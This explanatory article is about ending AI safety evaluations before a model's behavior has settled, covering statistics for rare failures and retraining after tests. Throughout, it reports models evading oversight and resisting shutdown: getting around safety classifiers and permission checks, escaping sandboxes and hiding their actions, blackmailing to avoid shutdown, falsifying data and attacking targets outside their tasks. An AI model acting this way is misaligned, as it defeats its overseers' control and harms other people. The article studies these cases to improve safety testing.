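# Ending AI safety evaluation before a model's behavior has settled

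## What it means to end a safety evaluation too early

A safety evaluation is a set of tests that shows whether an AI model can do harmful things or tends to do them, such as helping someone build a weapon, breaking into computers, deceiving its user or continuing to work after the user tells it to stop. Developers run most of these tests and invite outside groups to run others. The tests usually come before a decision about release and end with a verdict, most often that the risk is low enough to go ahead. An evaluation ends too early when the testers reach that verdict before the evidence supports it. Research on medical diagnosis calls this mistake premature closure. AI testing has a further difficulty that medicine mostly lacks, because the model, the software around it and the people who use it can all change after the tests. A verdict that was sound when the testers reached it may be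 wrong a few months later.

### From training to release

Developers build a large language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then shapes its behavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first fine-tunes the pretrained model on ideal responses written by people or earlier models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, reward signals rate the answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights shape the model's final behavior.

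During training, the company saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It may also make a "helpful-only" variant without safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Testers therefore rarely examine only one version of the model. Most results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published document on the testing of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, come from the final checkpoint. However, the experts who tried to get the model's help with biological and chemical weapons generally used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, which Anthropic considered representative. Users receive the release version, which combines a specific set of weights, a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation) and the surrounding software.

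The tests listed in OpenAI's 2025 account are automated evaluations on fixed datasets, hands-on checks by experienced staff, safety evaluations that can block a launch, and finally an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version. Internal use starts before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the path to release into research in sealed-off environments, internal deployment and external deployment. Before staff began to use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely on February 24, 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, the first time it had done so before internal use.

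Outside testers usually get a narrower view. METR, a research organization that evaluates frontier models, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks. METR (2026) noted that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Three months earlier, METR (2026) had run Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities because it had too few hard tasks. It still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend across earlier models and on a little extra information from Anthropic. The observations METR (2026) published on Claude Mythos 5.2 dated from September 23 and concerned a checkpoint called "Model 3 Early", whereas the model was released on November 9.

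The developer decides when testing is over. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision based on the release candidate and the trend across earlier checkpoints. Public rules also leave the decision to developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which signatories proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. It also quotes California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to describe how they review their assessments when they decide to deploy.

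A few policies tie the decision to a number. xAI's criterion for deployment, for example, is that the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. Most policies rely more on judgment, and Anthropic acknowledged in the Mythos Preview card that its own assessments increasingly do too. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes". Mowshowitz thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but wants to know what score would have led to a different one. This amounts to asking for a stopping rule, a condition set in advance for when testing may end and with what verdict. Without one, testing tends to end when the results look stable to the people in charge.

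### Two meanings of "stable results"

Results can look stable because the estimate of the failure rate has settled. Suppose testers run a model 10,000 times and see 20 failures, a rate of 0.2%. The standard error, which measures how much such an estimate typically varies by chance, is √(0.002 × 0.998 / 10,000), or about 0.045 percentage points. Another 30,000 runs would halve it, and by then the estimate would hardly change from one day to the next.

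All those runs used one checkpoint, one system prompt and one collection of inputs, so their agreement is evidence only about sampling error. No number of repeat runs on the same checkpoint can show whether the system has settled, meaning that the behavior being measured has stopped changing. Opinion polls have the same limit. Interviewing 50,000 voters instead of 1,000 gives a more precise estimate of what the electorate thinks this week, but voters may still change their minds before the election. Conversely, a developer can freeze a model completely and still know little about it after 50 runs.

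Test scores can stay flat across several versions of a model while the model keeps changing, because scores near the top of a test have little room to rise. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had saturated many of the company's most concrete, objectively scored evaluations. A test of covert influence campaigns, which used simulated people as targets, appeared saturated for Mythos 5.1, and the company classed the result as inconclusive. That seems right, since a saturated test cannot show that a capability has stopped growing.

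### The failure rate as a formula

A formula helps to keep the moving parts separate. Let the failure rate at time t be the share of uses in which the system shows some specified unwanted behavior:

r_t = Σ_x D_t(x) · P(failure | x; θ_t, s_t)

Here x is a kind of input, meaning a request and the situation it arrives in. D_t(x) is the input distribution, the share of all uses that x makes up at time t. The model's weights are θ_t, and s_t stands for the system prompt and the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. The formula multiplies how common each kind of input is by how often the system fails on it, then adds up the products. The expected number of failures is r_t times the number of uses.

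A change in D, θ or s alone can shift the rate. An example for s is Anthropic's 5.1 release, in which Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. When Anthropic tested the model on its own website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests.

A change in D is easier to overlook because it can happen without the developer doing anything. For example, a hypothetical assistant might receive two kinds of request while its developer leaves the weights and software unchanged.

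| Kind of request | Chance of failure | Share during testing | Share six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 0.1% | 95% | 75% |
| Long task with tools | 2.1% | 5% | 25% |

During testing, the failure rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2.1% = 0.2%. Six months later, it is 0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 2.1% = 0.6%. The rate has tripled, although the assistant responds to each request as it did before. With a million uses in each period, expected failures rise from 2,000 to 6,000. If uses also grow to ten million in the later period, expected failures rise to 60,000.

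Even a very low rate can produce many cases at high volume. While staff used Mythos 5.1 internally, Anthropic's monitoring detected it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching helper agents with permission checks disabled. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. At exactly 0.01%, ten million completions would include 1,000 cases.

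The formula gives trivial and catastrophic failures the same weight, so each serious kind of failure needs its own rate. An average over ordinary traffic is also the wrong summary for deliberate misuse, because an attacker picks the inputs and scaffold that work best. To assess misuse, testers rely on elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge later.

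### When behavior counts as settled

A claim that a model's behavior has settled is useful only if a test can show it to be false. A workable definition requires testers to write down four things beforehand: a specific failure, a set of inputs X, a bound ε, and the versions or periods to compare. If R_i is the failure rate of version or period i on X, behavior has settled on X, within ε, when |R_{i+1} − R_i| < ε for each successive pair. Testers should apply the bound separately to each important group of inputs, since a rise in one group and a fall in another can cancel out in the average.

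The testers also have to show that the difference is small, and failing to find one isn't enough. Suppose the rate is near 0.2% and the bound is 0.1 percentage points. With 1,000 runs per version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 points, twice the bound, so the comparison can't show whether the difference is within the bound. With 100,000 runs per version, the standard error is about 0.02 points, which is small enough for the comparison to be informative.

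Ten updates that each raise the rate by 0.09 percentage points would all pass a bound of 0.1, but together they would take the rate from 0.2% to 1.1%. It is therefore sensible to compare each new version with both its predecessor and the version originally evaluated.

Repeated testing on a fixed set of inputs reveals behavioral drift, a change over time in how a deployed system responds to the same inputs. This testing misses changes in what users send. The assistant in the table would pass every comparison on a fixed set while its failure rate in use tripled. Detecting that increase requires fresh samples of real traffic, so anyone who claims that behavior has settled should state whether the evidence comes from fixed inputs or fresh traffic.

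### Premature closure in medicine

The standard reference for premature closure is a study of doctors' mistakes, *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005). It examined 100 cases of diagnostic error involving internists, drawn from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, quality-assurance work and voluntary reports. The evidence came from medical records and, where possible, interviews with the doctors. Ninety of the cases involved injury, including 33 deaths. The study found only "no fault" errors in seven cases and identified 548 contributing factors in the other 93, or 5.9 per case. Organizational factors such as poor procedures, teamwork and communication played a part in 65% of the cases, and errors of thinking in 74%.

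Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon. The doctors most often had trouble putting the information together, and the most common cause was premature closure, which the study defines as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* notes that other research has also found it to be the most common cognitive error among physicians.

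The study is limited because it contains only errors. Doctors who stop at their first idea are presumably often right, but the study cannot show how often. The reviewers also knew that each diagnosis had turned out wrong, and AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, warns of hindsight and outcome bias in this kind of research.

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 fourth-year medical students 12 written cases. They planted a misleading detail at the beginning of some cases and at the end of others, such as a history of prostate cancer in a patient with cirrhosis of the liver. On a scale from 0 to 1, average accuracy was 0.27 without the detail, 0.17 with it at the end and 0.11 with it at the beginning. Only the early detail significantly shortened reading time, from 0.49 to 0.44 seconds per word. This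 suggests that students who met a tempting answer first paid less attention to the rest of the case. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the instructions told students to work fast and that first impressions are often right. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues also concede that confirmation bias could produce the same pattern.

Much of this also applies to AI testing. A reassuring early result makes further searching feel unnecessary, even though the developer may already have contrary evidence. OpenAI, for example, launched an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 although some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Release dates and ten-day access windows are organizational causes of stopping early. Longer evaluation can also change the conclusion. Anthropic found oversights late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.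 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company first thought its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy, and concluded after further evaluations that it did. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was also revising the policy itself.

The comparison with medical diagnosis fails in two other ways. A doctor's hasty diagnosis usually names a disease, which later symptoms can contradict, whereas a hasty tester usually concludes that nothing serious is wrong, and a week without problems seems to confirm it. A model may also recognize that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result, while a patient's organs do not change how they function because a doctor is examining them.

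The largest difference from medical diagnosis is that a model can be retrained after it is evaluated, whereas a disease such as cirrhosis may progress after diagnosis but remains the same disease. A tester can weigh every reasonable alternative, reach the right verdict on one checkpoint and still be wrong about the release version, because someone has since changed the weights or the scaffold, or because new users have arrived. More care before the verdict would not have prevented that error. Catching it takes a new test, and testers can decide when to run one by setting a re-evaluation trigger, which is a change or event, named in advance, that reopens a finished evaluation.

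## Why a clean test can precede failures in use

A model can pass its tests and then fail in use even if the weights, system prompt, scaffold and input distribution do not change. The failure rate stays the same, but the number of failures grows with use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure too rare to show up in testing can therefore happen every day after release.

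Success percentages tend to obscure how many failures to expect in wide use. Rates of 99.9% and 99.999% both look nearly perfect, but the first means 1,000 failures per million uses and the second means 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compared models that all scored above 99.9% and found that their estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

### The rule of three

Suppose testers run a model n times, independently, and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

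(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. The result, called the rule of three, is that zero failures in n independent runs gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

With 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, or 10,000 failures a day at 10 million uses a day. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. Lowering the bound to ten failures a day would take three million clean runs.

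Drug developers face the same problem when a side effect does not appear in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, explains that regulators then require the rule of three. It also warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The same caution applies to AI, since the 0.1% calculated from 3,000 clean runs is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it.

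The rule also assumes that graders recognize every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If graders catch only half of a model's failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Independence is harder to achieve because testers often write many prompts from one template. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction that divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 prompts then count as about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.34%, or 34,000 failures a day. Kaur calls this a first approximation, but clustering always weakens a clean result. The rule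 also requires testers to fix the number of runs in advance. Sequential tests, which let testers act on results as they arrive, need different bounds.

### The chance of catching a rare failure

The same formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives the chance that testing will reveal a failure at least once. For a one-in-a-million failure and 10,000 tests, this is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%. At 10 million uses a day, the same failure would occur about ten times a day.

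Most of the probabilities in the table below come from Kaur, and those in the bottom row and last column were calculated the same way. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100.

| True failure rate | Clean result in 520 runs | In 2,100 runs | In 10,000 runs | In 100,000 runs | Expected failures in 10 million uses |
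|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 10 |

Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless, and the top row supports that view. If testers want to know whether a failure rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by about 14. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3. A clean test is therefore good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. For the rarest categories, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

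Skilled attackers can find failures in far fewer attempts than an ordinary benchmark. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign (an organized attempt to make a model misbehave) succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure. But the two percentages are invented, and Kaur notes that developers almost never report how often their own campaigns succeed against a model known to be unsafe. Red teaming also does not measure how often failures will occur. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that automated red teaming shifts the inputs toward prompts that cause failures, so its success rate is not the failure rate under any chosen distribution of prompts.

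### Forecasting failures from near misses

Counting failures discards information about how close the model came to failing. A language model normally chooses its words at random, according to probabilities it computes, so it may refuse a request a thousand times and comply on the next attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

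Those increases may be partly due to grading errors. Another AI model judged the answers, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag an average of one answer per request, even if the model never misbehaved.

Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces a given behavior its elicitation probability. In the formula for the failure rate, this is P(failure | x; θ, s). They use it to define three measures of risk for a deployment in which the model receives n queries with elicitation probabilities p_1, …, p_n:

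- The worst-query risk is the highest of these probabilities.
- The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst-query risk is negligible, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

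Jones and colleagues forecast all three from a much smaller test, using what they call the Gumbel-tail method:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 scores as high as the top score, and about two in 1,000 score as high as the second.
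3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to get the score that one query in n should exceed, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. The method assumes the Gumbel pattern, for which the line is approximately straight at high scores.

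Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−6. On the forecast's fitted line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by 6/8, or 0.75. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^−4.5, and the worst in 10 million about 10^−1.9, or 1.3%. Testers who ran each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures, but the worst query in a deployment of 10 million would cause one about once in 80 attempts.

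To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safeguards write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They split the queries into small simulated tests and large simulated deployments. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes only one pass through the model. They compared the forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones.

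In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

The average error was less impressive, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the true probabilities were so small that even an error this large matters little in practice. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing key information. The average error in that experiment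 was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports an average error of 0.05 on a probability scale from 0 to 1, against 0.12 for the baseline. The paper reports a much smaller advantage, 0.14 against 0.18, for cases in which no test query had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. Those are the cases in which a developer most needs a forecast.

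All these results assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. They hope that past traffic will often be representative, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications.

Without this assumption, neither the forecast nor the rule of three limits the failure rate in use. All the failures could come from a kind of request that the test set hardly contains. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of similarity in meaning, the benchmark prompts scored 0.19 with each other but only 0.055 with the real queries. This does not show that the benchmarks are bad models of deliberate attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real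 attacks that could be used to check.

### When the forecast is too high or too low

The forecast can be inaccurate even when both sets are drawn from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyzed its errors mathematically and found that chance usually pushes it too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but the true rarity of that score varies from test to test and averages about one in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The method therefore overestimates how common the highest scores are, and the line rises too steeply. The conference abstract of this research, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, calls over-prediction "the safety-favorable direction". Over-prediction is still a poor safety margin, because its size depends on the model and the test.

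The forecast can be too low if risk rises faster among rare prompts than the line predicts, or if the test contains no examples of a rare, dangerous kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a kind that occurs once in 100 million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. The highest test scores would then come only from ordinary prompts, so extending the line could not reveal the dangerous ones.

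Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had found underestimates in only 34% of their forecasts. The results may differ because Jones and colleagues had one model write all the queries on a topic from one set of instructions, whereas real users send a more varied mixture. If so, the 34% figure is too optimistic for real traffic.

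Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make its failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, forecast the deployment results from the test results, and fine-tune the model to reduce the error. They tried this on a game in which the model must keep a password secret. A few attacks in the game are unusually effective, and the test usually misses them. The training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. A gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts.

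Such training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. In one run without the usual precautions, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Fine-tuning also produces new weights, so a developer who used this method late in testing would have to repeat the other safety tests.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

The forecast needs elicitation probabilities, and measuring small ones by repeated sampling is expensive. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in 10,000, 500 samples have only a 5% chance of containing one. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, in which researchers sample from a distribution where the rare event is common and then correct for the difference. They created an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations, sampled k answers from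 it, and estimated the original model's risk as

(1/k) · Σ_i h(y_i) · p(y_i) / q(y_i)

Here h(y_i) is 1 if answer y_i is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(y_i) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and q(y_i) is the probability that the unsafe version gives it. A harmful answer that is 100 times as likely under the unsafe version therefore counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used one-tenth to one-twentieth as many samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

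The estimates that took less compute also showed how much the chance of a harmful answer depends on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most effective paraphrase raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. A clean result on one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when the next user asks the same thing. Angell and colleagues could still use a sample of 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the rest. But they split the paraphrases at random, so many of those outside the sample were probably rewordings of questions already in it.

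Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but outside testers often lack. The experiments with it covered only single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a variant that no longer refuses requests. They measure how often various blends comply and extend the trend to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, this took up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. However, they scored the method on whether it could tell which prompts would succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts, which is easier than estimating the success rate accurately. The trend is also an empirical pattern that may not hold for other models.

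Even elaborate methods can miss events that are rarer still. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and estimated the probability as exactly zero. The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. When underestimates were penalized much more than overestimates, a method that tended to overestimate did best. Preferring overestimates is sensible for catastrophic risks.

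Eshra and colleagues' method requires only a model's answers, so outside testers could use it. They generate random prompts, keep those that bring the model closest to a specified failure, explore variations of them, and repeat with a stricter threshold. Multiplying the shares that pass each threshold gives the overall probability. If a tenth pass at each of four stages, the result is one in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But their prompts are sequences of tokens generated from random numbers, and they warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployment. Deployment simulation, the subject of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), uses realistic traffic instead, but they note that it loses precision when failures are very rare.

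## Training that continues after the tests

All the methods for estimating rare failures assume that the model's weights are fixed. In practice, the weights often change after much of the testing is done. The developer may continue post-training to make the model follow instructions better, or train away a failure that testers have just found. A company that obtains the model may fine-tune it on its own data, for example to turn it into a support assistant. Developers also update models that people already use. The earlier test results apply to the new weights only to the extent that the tested behavior survived the extra training.

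### Tests of near-final checkpoints

Testing takes time, so evaluators often start on a checkpoint saved before training is finished. OpenAI's December 2024 system card for its o1 model applied results from a near-final checkpoint to later versions. The analyst Dylan Patel pointed out that o1 scored below its own preview version on many of OpenAI's benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run its dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well than the released model.

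Mowshowitz, who collected this exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that the card was meant to check o1 for dangerous capabilities before release, but OpenAI had checked a weaker model. Roon argued that such tests aim to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show its best performance. That argument seems backwards, because certifying a model as safe requires an upper limit on what it can do, and a weaker checkpoint gives only a lower one. Mowshowitz did not expect o1 to be highly dangerous, but thought the same mistake could lead a company to misclassify a future model that was.

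xAI used a near-final release checkpoint for every evaluation in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). The card contains no results for the release version and no account of what changed in between. It lists an answer rate of 0.00 on harmful requests, for example, and readers have to trust that the last round of training left this rate where it was.

System cards from 2026 are more specific. In its June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that results come from the final checkpoint, with safeguards, unless otherwise noted. For biological and chemical risks, the company ran automated tests on several checkpoints and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score from any of them. This policy makes sense for capabilities, because it prevents one weak checkpoint from making the model look harmless.

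Taking the worst checkpoint works less well for behavior such as deception, which late training can change a great deal. According to *Overview*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, earlier versions of that model escaped from sandboxes (sealed-off environments), harvested credentials and deliberately covered up their actions. The final model did so much less. *Section 4a*, another part of the same summary, adds that Anthropic's early review window missed the most concerning behaviors, which emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. Late training made this model safer, but a tester who saw only an early checkpoint could not have known whether it would.

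Outside testers may get a version that differs from the one users receive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Apollo spent three days testing a "near-final, representative version". In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). These runs do not measure how much the rate changed during the remaining training. Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence, because its testing window was short and the model often mentioned that it might be in a test.

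The baselines in such cards can change too. OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it evaluated at launch.

### Fixing a failure and retesting

When testers find a failure, the obvious remedy is to train the model on examples of the right behavior and run the test again. The score usually improves, but the model's behavior may improve only on cases like those in the test.

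*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from several companies sometimes took extreme actions in tests based on fictional ethical dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas that resembled the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from the training cases, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

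A made-up example shows why the retest can look convincing. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of ethical dilemmas, both those that resemble the test and those that don't, and one dilemma in ten resembles the test. The developer trains on cases like the test until the model handles all of them correctly, but its behavior in other dilemmas stays the same. The test now shows a failure rate of 0%, while the true rate across all dilemmas is 0.9 × 20% = 18%. If the next three checkpoints also score 0%, the behavior has settled only on the kind of case the developer just trained on.

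Kutasov and colleagues looked for training that would carry over to new situations. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a short account of the research, reports that training on good responses to the dilemmas reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%. When the same responses also included the ethical reasoning behind them, the rate fell to 3%.

In another dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant, which faced none itself, gave them careful advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of this material improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test, and the model did better on a separate automated assessment. Because the advice looked nothing like the test, the better score is much stronger evidence that the model had learned something general than the same score would be after training on near-copies of the test.

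These are one company's results on its own older models. A separate assessment also stops being separate once the developer uses its results to decide what to train on next. After several rounds of fixing and retesting, the developer has in effect trained on that assessment too, even if none of its questions entered the training data.

One solution is to write new tests after training ends, so that the developer cannot have trained on them, even by accident. OpenAI did this for some of its Astra evaluations. One of them begins just after an automatic reviewer has blocked a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the model runs into an access error or a similar barrier while doing office work. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

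New tests still cover only their own kind of case. OpenAI gave Astra extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. Astra never attacked that target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs. The UK government's AI Security Institute then built its own simulated exercises, in which the model seemed to have internet access by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets such as open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so 12% may overstate what it would do on real networks. Even so, its behavior differed greatly between two tests with similar temptations.

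### Fine-tuning by customers

A developer controls its own late training but may know much less about what happens when customers fine-tune the model. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* that any loss of safety is then in the customer's checkpoint, not the one the developer released. The customer is usually best placed to measure that loss but may not know about it.

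Researchers have known for several years that fine-tuning on harmful examples can remove a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied this with two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They used two popular collections of instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, with all safety-related questions removed and 14,624 examples in each. They trained every combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which determines chance details of training such as the order of the examples. Each run made five passes through the data, and they saved a checkpoint after each. Including a control experiment, the study produced 150 checkpoints.

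Fraser and colleagues then sent each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and used another model to judge what share it fulfilled. Fine-tuning substantially raised this share for both models and both datasets, by an amount that depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, Llama models after four passes through Dolly fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. A customer who tests one fine-tuned copy and later repeats the training with the same settings therefore has a new model to test.

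In the control experiment, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the questions in the two datasets. The training procedure was the same, but the answers contained little that was new to the model. Harmfulness ended only slightly above its original level and far below the level after training on human-written answers. This suggests that the content or style of new data causes most of the increase in harmfulness.

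The score measures compliance, which is not quite the same as harm. The judge counted some essentially harmless answers as fulfilling a request for hate speech. The models were also much smaller than those most people use, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger ones.

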